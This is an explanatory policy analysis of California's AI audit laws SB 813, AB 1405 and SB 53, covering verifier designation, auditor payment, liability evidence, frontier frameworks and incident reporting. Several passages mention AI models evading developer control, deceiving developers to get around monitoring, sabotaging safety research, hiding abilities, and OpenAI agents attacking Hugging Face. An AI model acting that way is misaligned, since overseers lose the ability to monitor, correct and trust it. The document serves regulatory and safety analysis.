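The agency must first decide what applicants have to submit. At a minimum, they must give their qualifications, show how they meet the designation criteria, describe the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods they plan to use, and supply documents that let the agency check all this. The agency will therefore need people who can tell a good test from a bad one. An applicant might propose to measure a model's biological weapons risk with a multiple-choice biology exam. Such an exam is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but it shows much less than an experiment on whether novices get further in the laboratory with the model's help.

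The criteria must draw on existing standards and practices from governments, standards bodies, auditors and AI companies. The agency must consider whether an IVO can assess risks and choose suitable metrics, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses. Because the agency has to consider these points rather than require them, it could in theory designate an organization that falls short on one of them, although it would struggle to defend choosing an organization with no technical experts.

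The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. They must take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
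- lapses in cybersecurity.

The July draft did not include cybersecurity. Cybersecurity belongs there because an IVO may hold a detailed account of how to get dangerous help from a model, which a thief could steal and use.

The first version of the plan, from 2025, let the Attorney General revoke a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The final law omits this ground. An IVO that repeatedly approves dangerous models risks losing its designation only if the agency treats its record as a sign of incompetence or poor standards.

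#### Working groups

The agency must convene working groups of AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, among others, to help it identify standards and develop its criteria and procedures. The Assembly committee's staff had suggested working groups in July to address the California Chamber of Commerce's doubts about the commissioners' expertise. The groups also address an older complaint from TechNet, a technology trade association, that the 2025 plan left out people with industry experience.

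The drawback is that engineers from AI companies will help write the rules for choosing their employers' assessors. Competing companies are unlikely to agree on a rule that favors one of them, which offers some protection, but they all have an interest in quick, cheap assessments. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature, but it has no deadline for doing so.

#### Reusing existing audits

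The agency must, as far as practicable, align its criteria with existing audit standards and avoid duplicate work. It should accept a report or audit prepared for a "substantially similar" requirement if that document also meets SB 813's requirements.

This provision dates from the version of the bill with the commission, whose standards would have applied to AI systems, so a developer could have used one audit for two purposes. In the final law, the requirements apply to organizations that want to become IVOs, and developers have no duty under SB 813 that an old audit could satisfy. The most natural use of the provision now is to let an applicant submit an existing audit, such as a recent outside review of its laboratory's quality controls, instead of paying for another one.

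#### Gaps in the agency's instructions

The final law doesn't say how long a designation lasts. It also doesn't provide for fees, although earlier drafts would have charged applicants and IVOs to cover the program's cost. Unless the agency finds another source, the money will probably come from the state's general budget.

In July, the Chamber asked whether the commission's standards would have to go through California's formal rulemaking process, with public notice and comment. The committee's staff thought the bill could require this. The final law requires the agency only to publish its criteria online, review them regularly, and state that they are not an endorsement of any AI system. California's general rulemaking law may still apply, which would make January 2028 a tight deadline.

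### Who pays an IVO

An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that make the payment or its amount depend on the result.

A developer can lawfully pay $500,000 for an assessment if the price is reasonable and doesn't depend on the outcome. It can't offer another $100,000 for a favorable report or hold back the last installment until it gets one. A fee above the market rate would also break the rule, but that rate will be hard to establish at first, when only a few organizations can do the work and only a few developers want it.

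The rule doesn't cover the more ordinary, unwritten pressure on an IVO, which may lose next year's contract if it writes a harsh report. The law's general requirements help somewhat. An IVO must make sure that financial relationships don't affect its judgment, must not depend on the company for its operations or management, and must be free of the company's control when it reaches conclusions. The agency could read these requirements as limiting how much of an IVO's income comes from one client, but SB 813, like AB 1405, sets no such limit itself.

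In-kind support from AI companies is another difficulty. Stan gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free, and it relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. METR was not an IVO, since none exist yet. If it had been, the credits would probably not have broken the payment rule, because they were not a fee that depended on the findings. It would have been harder to decide whether an investigator that needs the company's own model to do its work is "operationally" dependent on the company.

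### The annual report

Each IVO must send an annual report to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency designated the first IVO in January 2028, that IVO's first report would arrive in January 2029 at the earliest.

The report must summarize the IVO's standards and methods, and describe any changes to the information in its application. It must also describe changes in governance or funding that bear on its independence. For example, an IVO that came to get most of its money from one developer would have to disclose that. The IVO may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe and justify the redactions in any published version, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

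The legislature won't learn much about AI risk from this, because the IVO doesn't have to report how many assessments it did, whom it assessed or what it found. Earlier drafts required a report on whether existing safeguards and testing resources were adequate for the risks certifiers had seen. That would have given legislators some evidence for deciding whether to make audits compulsory.

### What the law leaves voluntary

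Under Section 8898.4, nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo a covered AI audit, and failing to follow a standard under the law does not by itself make a company liable.

An IVO also doesn't have to audit compliance with state law "in order to register with the agency". The word "register" is left over from an earlier draft, which referred to registered rather than designated IVOs. The provision most likely means that an organization can become an IVO without doing compliance audits. This clarification is necessary because the law defines an IVO as a kind of "AI auditor", and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, which are compliance audits. On their own, these definitions would exclude a laboratory that only tests whether models can help build weapons, even though the law is meant to attract such experts.

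### A completed audit as evidence

The last provision of section 8898.4 is what remains of the liability shield. It applies to lawsuits claiming that someone's development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm. The fact that the system was audited against a standard "identified under this chapter" is relevant evidence in these lawsuits but doesn't decide them.

Suppose that in 2030 a hospital uses an AI model to suggest drug doses. The model suggests ten times the correct dose for a patient, and the patient dies. The family sues the developer for negligence. A year earlier, the developer had paid an IVO to assess the model against a standard the agency had identified, and the IVO's report was favorable.

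Under the bill of March 2025, a valid certificate would have defeated the family's claim unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally. Under the April 2025 amendment, the court would have presumed that the developer took due care, and the family could have rebutted that presumption with, for example, emails in which engineers discussed the dosing errors before release. The law as enacted gives the developer neither advantage. The developer can tell the jury about the audit, the family can point out that the IVO tested for cyberattacks and never looked at doses, and the jury can decide how much weight the audit deserves.

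Plaintiffs can also use the rule. If the IVO had warned about dosing errors and the developer had ignored the warning, the family would cite the audit. The family couldn't win solely because the developer had never had an audit. It is less clear whether they could cite the missing audit as one sign of carelessness, because the rule covers only audits that took place.

The wording makes the "fact" of an audit relevant but doesn't mention its findings, so whether a jury can read the report will depend on the ordinary rules of evidence. It is also unclear which audits qualify. The July draft referred to standards "published" under the law, because a commission was going to publish some. The final version refers to standards "identified" under the law, but the agency's main task is to write criteria for choosing IVOs, and nothing clearly requires it to publish a list of standards for auditing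 AI systems. If such a list existed, any auditor, not just an IVO, could benefit from the rule.

The rule may not matter much in practice. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the 2025 bill, argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed reasonable safety standards. If they are right, a developer could use a good audit in its defense without SB 813. The rule mainly excludes the positions that an audit is irrelevant or that it settles the case.

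### IVOs and registered auditors

| | IVO under SB 813 | Registered AI auditor under AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| How to get the status | The agency judges the applicant's expertise | The auditor files the required information and pays a fee |
| Typical work | Assessing the risks of a system or model | Assessing controls a company needs to comply with state law |
| Main date | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 |
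| Work that requires the status | None | Offering, selling or conducting covered AI audits |
| Regular reports to the state | Annual | None, apart from keeping the registry entry up to date |

SB 813 does not exempt IVOs from AB 1405, so an IVO that also sells covered AI audits must register under AB 1405 from 2029 onward. In 2028, it could still do those audits without registering.

A developer could hire the same IVO to assess risk and to check compliance. If the developer asks whether a new model can plan a cyberattack, the IVO is assessing risk and doesn't have to register. If the developer asks whether its staff ran all the cyberattack tests promised in its published safety framework, as SB 53 requires, the IVO is checking compliance and must register. AB 1405's rules on independence, reports and record-keeping would apply only to the compliance check. A single contract will often include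 both questions, so most IVOs that work for large developers will probably register to be safe.

A registered auditor, such as an accounting firm, never has to become an IVO to audit compliance with SB 53. It might still apply, because designation as an IVO is the only official sign in California that someone has reviewed an AI auditor's skills. SB 813 sets no penalty for falsely claiming to be an IVO, although the state's general laws against deceptive business practices would probably cover it.

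### The case for IVOs

Fathom mainly argues that technology changes faster than statutes. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that the model "keeps pace with the technology instead of freezing a single test into law". A test for dangerous chatbots written into law in 2023 would have missed most of what matters about AI agents in 2026, whereas an IVO can replace its tests in a week. Freedman also argued that companies would get a credible way to show that their safeguards work.

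In its letter to the Senate, Fathom compared IVOs to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the cybersecurity frameworks of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and LEED, a rating system for green buildings. The accounting comparison supports a voluntary law less than Fathom suggests, since companies follow the board's standards largely because federal securities regulators require public companies to do so. LEED is a closer comparison because many developers seek a rating to attract tenants. But tenants can understand a LEED rating, and SB 813 no longer provides any rating or certificate for companies to show.

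Fathom made a stronger argument for the federal FRONTIER Act. Freedman called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". As Fathom describes it, the bill would license competing verifiers and hold both verifiers and AI companies to one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. SB 813 allows competition but lacks a common standard, and its list of reasons for suspending an IVO doesn't include real-world outcomes.

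Other supporters also lost features they had praised. The Alliance for Secure AI told the Assembly committee that SB 813 "gets something right" by creating a standing commission and giving companies that exceed the minimum a way to prove it. Legislators cut both within two months.

AI companies supported the bill for somewhat different reasons. Lehane, stating OpenAI's position, said that frontier developers currently "largely set their own rules" and that democratically accountable standards with independent verification would be an improvement. He also said that AI adoption depends on public trust, so safeguards serve the industry too.

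Anthropic also endorsed the bill, according to Gizmodo, though its own proposals are much more demanding. According to staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company called in June 2026 for a rule requiring developers to hire independent evaluators. The evaluators would get unredacted risk reports and access to the most capable models, and would publish a review in which they could disagree with the developer. SB 813 gives an IVO none of these rights. Both companies could easily support the law because it requires nothing of them, so their endorsements are weak evidence that it will change how they behave.

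### The dispute over the liability shield

Some of the most prominent researchers in AI supported the original plan. In April 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the open letter announced in Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025). A group of academics and civil society experts told the Senate committee that the bill would encourage companies to find and reduce foreseeable risks while giving them legal clarity. The liability defense made this plausible, because developers fear large lawsuits and a certificate that protected them would have justified a great deal of expensive safety work.

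The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff replied that liability already gives companies a reason to keep looking for dangers, and that the shield would remove that reason, leaving certified developers with little incentive to do more than the certificate required. The staff argued that a company using the product would be better off not looking for problems, because knowing about them might make any harm look intentional. They also warned of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers compete for clients by lowering their standards.

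A coalition that included the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy gave another example, in which an armed AI drone accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. If the drone's AI was certified, its developer would escape liability, even if the Attorney General had already begun to remove the certifier. The coalition thought the legislature should simply regulate AI companies as it regulates makers of other dangerous products.

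The critics of the 2025 bill had the better argument, especially since nobody yet knew how reliable the certifiers would be. Supporters could fairly say that lawsuits come only after the harm and that courts are slow to judge new technology, but those are reasons to add audits to liability, and the bill replaced liability with audits. The final evidence rule resolves nearly all of the critics' objection. A jury might still be too impressed by a state-designated auditor, but the family's lawyers can address that in the ordinary way.

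### Who will volunteer

Removing the shield also removed the main reason to take part. TechNet opposed the bill in any form, but it was correct when it complained in January 2026 that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

The Senate committee's staff had suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers, consumers and government purchasing officers could be another incentive. A hospital choosing between two models might well prefer the one that an IVO has assessed. This incentive works best for companies that sell to cautious institutions. A developer that gives its model away or knows that an assessment would go badly has the least reason to seek one, so the companies that most need an outside check are the least likely to ask for it.

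The best defense of SB 813 is that, like the registry, it prepares for a later requirement. If California or Congress requires audits in 2029, it can use a group of organizations that have already been vetted. That is a reasonable use of two years, provided that some developers hire IVOs in the meantime. Without clients, an IVO gains no experience, and its designation shows only that it submitted a good application.

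### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

The payment rule, which bans conditional fees, is the law's main safeguard against lenient paid assessors. It removes the crudest form of corruption. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, but accounting has many other safeguards, including compulsory audits, professional discipline and investors who can sue. A company that hires an IVO voluntarily can stop having assessments altogether, whereas compulsory audits only let a company change its auditor.

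Public money would address the problem more directly. Anthropic's June proposals included government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Stan contrasts METR's reliance on OpenAI's credits with the European Union's appointment of 60 independent experts in June 2026. SB 813 does not provide such funding, but it does not prevent an IVO from finding it. A philanthropic foundation could already pay for assessments, but it would still need the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public.

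## SB 53: the frontier safety duties an auditor could check

AB 1405 and SB 813 contain no rules on how to build or release an AI model. The main state rules for the most powerful models are in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

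The companies write much of the content themselves. In July 2025 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and "will have to follow them" (Bloomberg Law, *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025). An auditor checking SB 53 compliance will therefore mostly compare a company's conduct with its own promises.

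### Which models and companies the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes. If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which puts the model over the threshold.

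A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has itself used or intends to use the amount of computing power that defines such a model. A startup that downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it using much less computing power therefore seems to fall outside the law.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory owned by a large company has to count its parent's revenue. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 takes on the heavier duties in 2029.

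Developers don't have to publish how much computing power they used, so an auditor who doubted whether a model was covered would need the training logs. When the California Department of Technology advises the legislature on changing the law's three definitions, it must consider how easily outsiders could check whether a model or developer meets them. The department invites public comments on the definitions on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

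The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that a small company can also build a dangerous model and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The governor's expert working group had warned against such thresholds for the same reason. The critics were right about the risk, but a company's size affects how much paperwork it can handle, and SB 53 still gives smaller frontier developers some duties.

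### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
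- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

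These limits leave out some serious harms. A hundred thefts of $20 million each would cost $2 billion, but no single incident would reach the threshold. A cyberattack in which criminals direct the model at every step doesn't fit the second category, because humans are overseeing it. The July 2025 draft included models that merely "assist in a cyberattack".

A "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state, is one of four events:

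- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

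Only the last of these can occur without anyone getting hurt or losing property. The July 2025 draft counted any theft of weights as an incident. That month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that would also have made developers report the first time a model crossed one of their own danger thresholds. Under the final law, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would have no duty to report it until someone was harmed. An auditor who discovered the theft might find that the company had broken its own security promises, but not the reporting rule.

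### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practices
2. setting and testing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards based on the results of those tests
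4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model has changed enough to need a new public report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself so that all of this actually happens
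10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The ninth subject is the closest to what auditors call internal controls. For example, a developer might write that a safety officer must sign off on every release, and an auditor could then ask for the signatures.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety or detail for any of the ten subjects. The July 2025 draft required developers to describe their procedures "in specific detail", but the final law doesn't. A sentence such as "we consider international standards where appropriate" arguably covers the first subject, and no auditor could show that the company had broken it. According to Senator Wiener's office, SB 53 turns the developers' voluntary commitments into law. But a company with precise commitments now takes on more legal risk than one with vague commitments, which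 gives every company's lawyers a reason to remove numbers and deadlines. The Attorney General could argue that a nearly empty framework isn't a compliant document, but SB 53 gives little guidance on where to draw the line.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years. An auditor would need that version, because companies often have the best reason to redact the details of their safeguards.

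SB 53 has no general rule on keeping records of safety tests. If a developer doesn't promise in its framework to keep them, an auditor who arrives two years after a release may find little to examine.

### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

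A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. If a company loosens a safeguard on June 1, releases a model under the looser rule on June 10, and publishes the new framework on June 30, it has met the deadline, but on the release date the public could see only the older, stricter version. The Attorney General might argue that the company had to comply with the published version until it was replaced. SB 53 doesn't clearly settle this, so an auditor should ask for every version of the framework and the dates on which the company adopted and published each one.

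### Public reports on new models

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and other steps the developers took under the framework. They can include these summaries in a system card, the document on capabilities and safety that many developers already publish with a new model.

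An auditor can add the most here by comparing the summary with the original results. If a company ran twelve tests and described only the ten with reassuring results, its summary might be misleading even if every sentence were true. The July 2025 draft would have required more information, including the company's reasons for releasing the model and the limits of the assessments behind that decision. With that information, outsiders could have checked more themselves.

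A company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to someone outside the company, unless the purpose is mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company that uses a model only in-house doesn't have to publish a report.

### Confidential summaries of internal use

A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. Developers file both these summaries and their incident reports through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

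These summaries are exempt from public records requests. The July 2025 draft would have required developers to publish their assessments. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies still thought quarterly reports were unnecessary, and worried that criminals or foreign governments could steal them from the state. The concern about theft is reasonable, and SB 53 responds to it by limiting access to staff with a specific need to know.

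If a company makes no assessment in a quarter, it seems to have nothing to summarize. An auditor should therefore start with the framework, which must describe how the company assesses internal use. If the framework requires an assessment before any extensive internal use and the company skipped it, the company has broken its framework even if it never missed a filing.

### Reporting incidents

A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

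SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, but doesn't define discovery. Suppose an automated monitor flags a model's deceptive behavior on March 1 and engineers confirm it on March 10. The deadline is March 16 if the alert counts as the discovery, and March 25 if the confirmation does. An auditor would need both dates and the reason for the nine-day gap. The trade groups complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, but developers can file an amended report later.

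The Office of Emergency Services may also accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's if the federal standard is at least as strict. A developer that chooses the federal standard must declare this to the office, and any failure to meet the standard then violates SB 53. An audit of reporting under a federal rule would normally fall outside AB 1405, but an audit of this reporting would check compliance with state law.

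### False and misleading statements

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading claims about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not make such claims about whether they have implemented and followed their framework. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

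An audit report could make it harder for the developer that paid for it to rely on this good-faith exception. If an auditor tells the developer in April that its staff skipped a promised test, the developer can hardly claim good faith when it tells customers in May that it followed its framework. It would have to correct the problem or stop making the claim.

### Whistleblowers

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not silence or punish certain employees for reporting that it has broken the law's safety and reporting rules. The same protection applies when they report that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. It covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who have the power to act.

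The protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer must tell them about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by giving them written notice every year. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

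If a company retaliates against an employee for making a report, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the company's action, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

Outside auditors don't get this protection. The July 2025 draft barred developers from using contracts to stop risk assessment firms and their staff from going to the Attorney General. By September the legislature had removed contractors from the protected group, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) were therefore not covered. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees only when they report the auditor, so it doesn't fill this gap. A developer can ask an audit firm to sign a strict confidentiality agreement, and the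 firm would have to rely on general law for any right to report what it found.

### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. A large frontier developer can face a penalty for failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report an incident or failing to follow its own framework.

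For a company that has just passed the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. Total penalties could be higher, because SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. If a company leaves a model on sale for 90 days without a promised safeguard, it may have committed one violation or many.

SB 53's penalty section doesn't cover smaller frontier developers. They still have to publish basic reports, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the law sets no fine if they don't. The whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code, outside the penalty section, and employees enforce them by suing.

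The July 2025 amendments proposed a scale of penalties. An unknowing, harmless violation would have cost at most $10,000, and a first offender would have had 30 days to fix it. A second knowing violation that created a material risk of death or catastrophe could have cost $10 million. The final law has neither the scale nor the 30-day period. The trade groups complained that a paperwork error could now cost $1 million, though a court that weighed severity would probably not impose that much.

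A voluntary audit could find such errors before the Attorney General does. But it would also produce a written list of violations, which the auditor must keep for ten years, and SB 53 doesn't guarantee a lower penalty for a company that looks for its own mistakes. Some lawyers will therefore advise companies against commissioning a voluntary audit.

### From a company's promise to a covered AI audit

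The operative text of the 2026 laws doesn't mention SB 53. The copies of AB 1405 from CalMatters and SB 813 from GovBuddy refer to it only in the Legislative Counsel's digest, a summary that precedes each bill and isn't part of the law. The laws' connection to SB 53 depends on the words "necessary for compliance with state law" in the definition of a covered AI audit.

A large developer might promise in its framework that two managers will approve any copying of a model's weights. Before SB 53, breaking that promise was an internal company matter. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so the developer now needs a working approval system to obey state law. An audit of that system is a covered AI audit, and from 2029 only a registered auditor may do it.

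The words "comply with" make this argument much easier. They weren't in the July 2025 draft, which required developers to write, implement and publish their protocols. The September version added them and dropped compulsory audits.

The argument doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers, which don't need a framework, or to promises that a company makes only in a blog post or a customer contract. It also may not apply to promises about lesser harms. SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, so a company accused of breaking a promise about human-directed cyberattacks could argue that the promise was never legally part of its framework. The company would struggle to win on that point if it had published the promise in the same document, under the same title, without marking it as separate.

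The table applies the definition to each of SB 53's main duties.

| Duty | Who has it | What an auditor would ask for | Example of a failure | Is the check a covered AI audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the framework | Large developers | Test results, safeguard logs and release approvals | Releasing a model without a promised safeguard | Yes |
| Publish a complete framework | Large developers | Public and unredacted copies, reasons for redactions | Leaving out one of the ten subjects | Probably, if the auditor examines how the company prepares it |
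| Review and update the framework | Large developers | Dated versions, records of the yearly review | Publishing a material change after 45 days | Yes |
| Publish transparency reports | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Release dates, reports and the original test results | Publishing the report a week after release | Yes |
| Send summaries on internal use | Large developers | Assessments, filing schedule and receipts | Assessing a risk but never sending the summary | Yes |
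| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Alerts, investigation notes and filed reports | Reporting 20 days after discovery | Yes |
| Avoid false or misleading statements | All frontier developers, with an extra rule for large ones | Public claims, the evidence for them and the approval process | Claiming that staff ran every promised test when they skipped one | Yes for the approval process, less clearly for the claims alone |
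| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers, with an internal channel at large ones | Notices, employment contracts and anonymized case records | A contract that bars reports to the Attorney General | Doubtful |

The last row is doubtful because the definition covers controls "implemented for an AI system or model", but a company sets up a whistleblower channel for its employees. An auditor could argue that the channel helps control the risks of the company's models. A firm that wants to avoid the question can register and include the channel in a wider audit.

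### What developers must disclose about third parties

SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to test a model. A large developer must describe in its framework its approach to using third parties, and disclose in each transparency report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that rarely uses them could probably meet both duties by saying so.

The law requires little detail about outside evaluators' work. The July 2025 draft would have required developers to disclose how long evaluators had access to the model before release, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer placed on their testing or on what they could publish. Under the final law, a developer could report that outside experts tested its model but omit that they had three days and no access to the version without safeguards.

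The developer can also bind itself to further duties in its framework. If it promises there that an outside laboratory will test every new model for biological weapons risk, it has to keep that promise. The laboratory doesn't need to register under AB 1405 for this testing, because it is a capability evaluation. A registered auditor could then check whether the laboratory got the promised access and whether the developer considered the results before release.

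### One release, three different questions

Suppose a company's framework has this rule: if a model completes more than 60% of the tasks in the company's cyberattack test, the company won't release it until a monitoring program catches at least 95% of simulated attacks. In May 2029 a new model completes 64% of the tasks. The monitor catches 91% of the attacks in its last test, but the company releases the model on June 1.

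A compliance auditor checks whether the company followed its framework. The auditor needs the framework that applied on June 1, both test results, and the release approval. The model scored above 60% and the monitor scored below 95%, so the company violated its framework, and therefore SB 53, whether or not anyone misused the model.

The auditor's job would be harder if the model had scored 57%. The rule would not apply, and the company could release the model without the monitor. A good auditor would still check whether staff ran the test as the framework described. If the framework gives the model ten attempts at each task and staff gave it one, the score is probably too low and the company has broken its promise. The auditor has to understand AI testing to notice this, but is only comparing what the company did with the company's own rules.

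A capability evaluator tests what the model can do. Suppose the model that scored 57% completes 75% of the same tasks when specialists give it better software tools. If the company promised in its framework to make a serious effort to find the model's full abilities, the gap is evidence that it fell short. If it promised only to run a fixed test, it may have complied fully and still released a model above its own danger threshold without the safeguard.

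The third question is whether the threshold was sensible. A model that completes 40% of the tasks might already be able to shut down a hospital's computers. A monitor that catches 95% of attacks would miss about 50 out of every 1,000. An auditor checking compliance with SB 53 has no legal standard for calling either threshold wrong. An independent verification organization designated under SB 813 could criticize them, but the developer could ignore the criticism, or even raise the 60% threshold to 80% with a published justification. This lack of a standard is the largest gap in SB 53, which is why the governor's later steps toward mandatory standards matter to auditors.

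### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Real frameworks are often less clear than the one in the example. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, according to its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*. OpenAI did so without definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

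The framework commits the company not to release a high-risk model before putting safeguards in place, as Fortune (2026) reported on February 5. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page lists some of these safeguards. The company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those for help stealing credentials, and used automated monitors that send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. An auditor could test each of these, for instance by checking which model answered a sample of flagged requests.

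The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that a different set of safeguards was missing, those meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but also called the wording "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported on February 10. The company said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model, which limited when high cyber capability called for the extra safeguards. In July, after a much more serious incident, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same kind of safeguard, Fortune (2026) reported.

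An auditor would have to work out what the framework required on the day of the release. If the safety report only explained what the wording already meant, OpenAI may well have complied. If it narrowed the promise, it arguably made a material change to the framework, which SB 53 requires a company to publish in modified form with a justification. The good-faith exception wouldn't resolve the question, because it covers statements and not a failure to follow the framework. Only a court can give a binding answer, so the audit report might have to set out both readings and explain which one the auditor finds more convincing.

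OpenAI treated the model as High out of caution, and a capability evaluation might have shown that it was below the threshold. An auditor should probably still hold the company to the safeguards for a High model, since OpenAI had announced that they applied. But if companies expect auditors to do this, they will have a reason to wait for definitive evidence before they treat a model as dangerous, which would make their frameworks less safe.

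### The audit clause that legislators dropped

The dropped July 2025 clause would have required developers to pay for yearly audits from 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its safety protocol, and which parts of the protocol, if any, were too unclear to judge.

The developer would have had to give the auditor the materials it produced to comply with the law and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. The audit team would have needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the technical safety of foundation models. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary. These summaries would have been exempt from public records requests, but the Attorney General would have published anonymized information about them every year. An auditor who broke the rules would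 have faced a penalty of up to $10,000, a small amount for a firm with a large developer as a client.

AB 1405 has no equivalent duty to report unclear promises, although a registered auditor could mention unclear wording among the limits of an audit.

The committee's staff defended the clause by comparing self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. That is a good argument for an outside auditor, but under SB 53 the auditor would still have checked developers against rules they had written themselves. The staff also cited the working group's report, which argued mainly for outside risk assessments because a large and varied group of people could test models and find dangers that developers had missed. A yearly compliance audit by one firm would have provided independence but few of the benefits of broader testing.

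The reasons for waiting were practical. Commenters on a draft of the working group's report had cited a shortage of mature evaluators, a lack of standards and difficulty getting access to models. The clause dealt with access directly and gave the field more than four years to solve the other two problems, so these concerns justified the delay better than they justified removing the clause.

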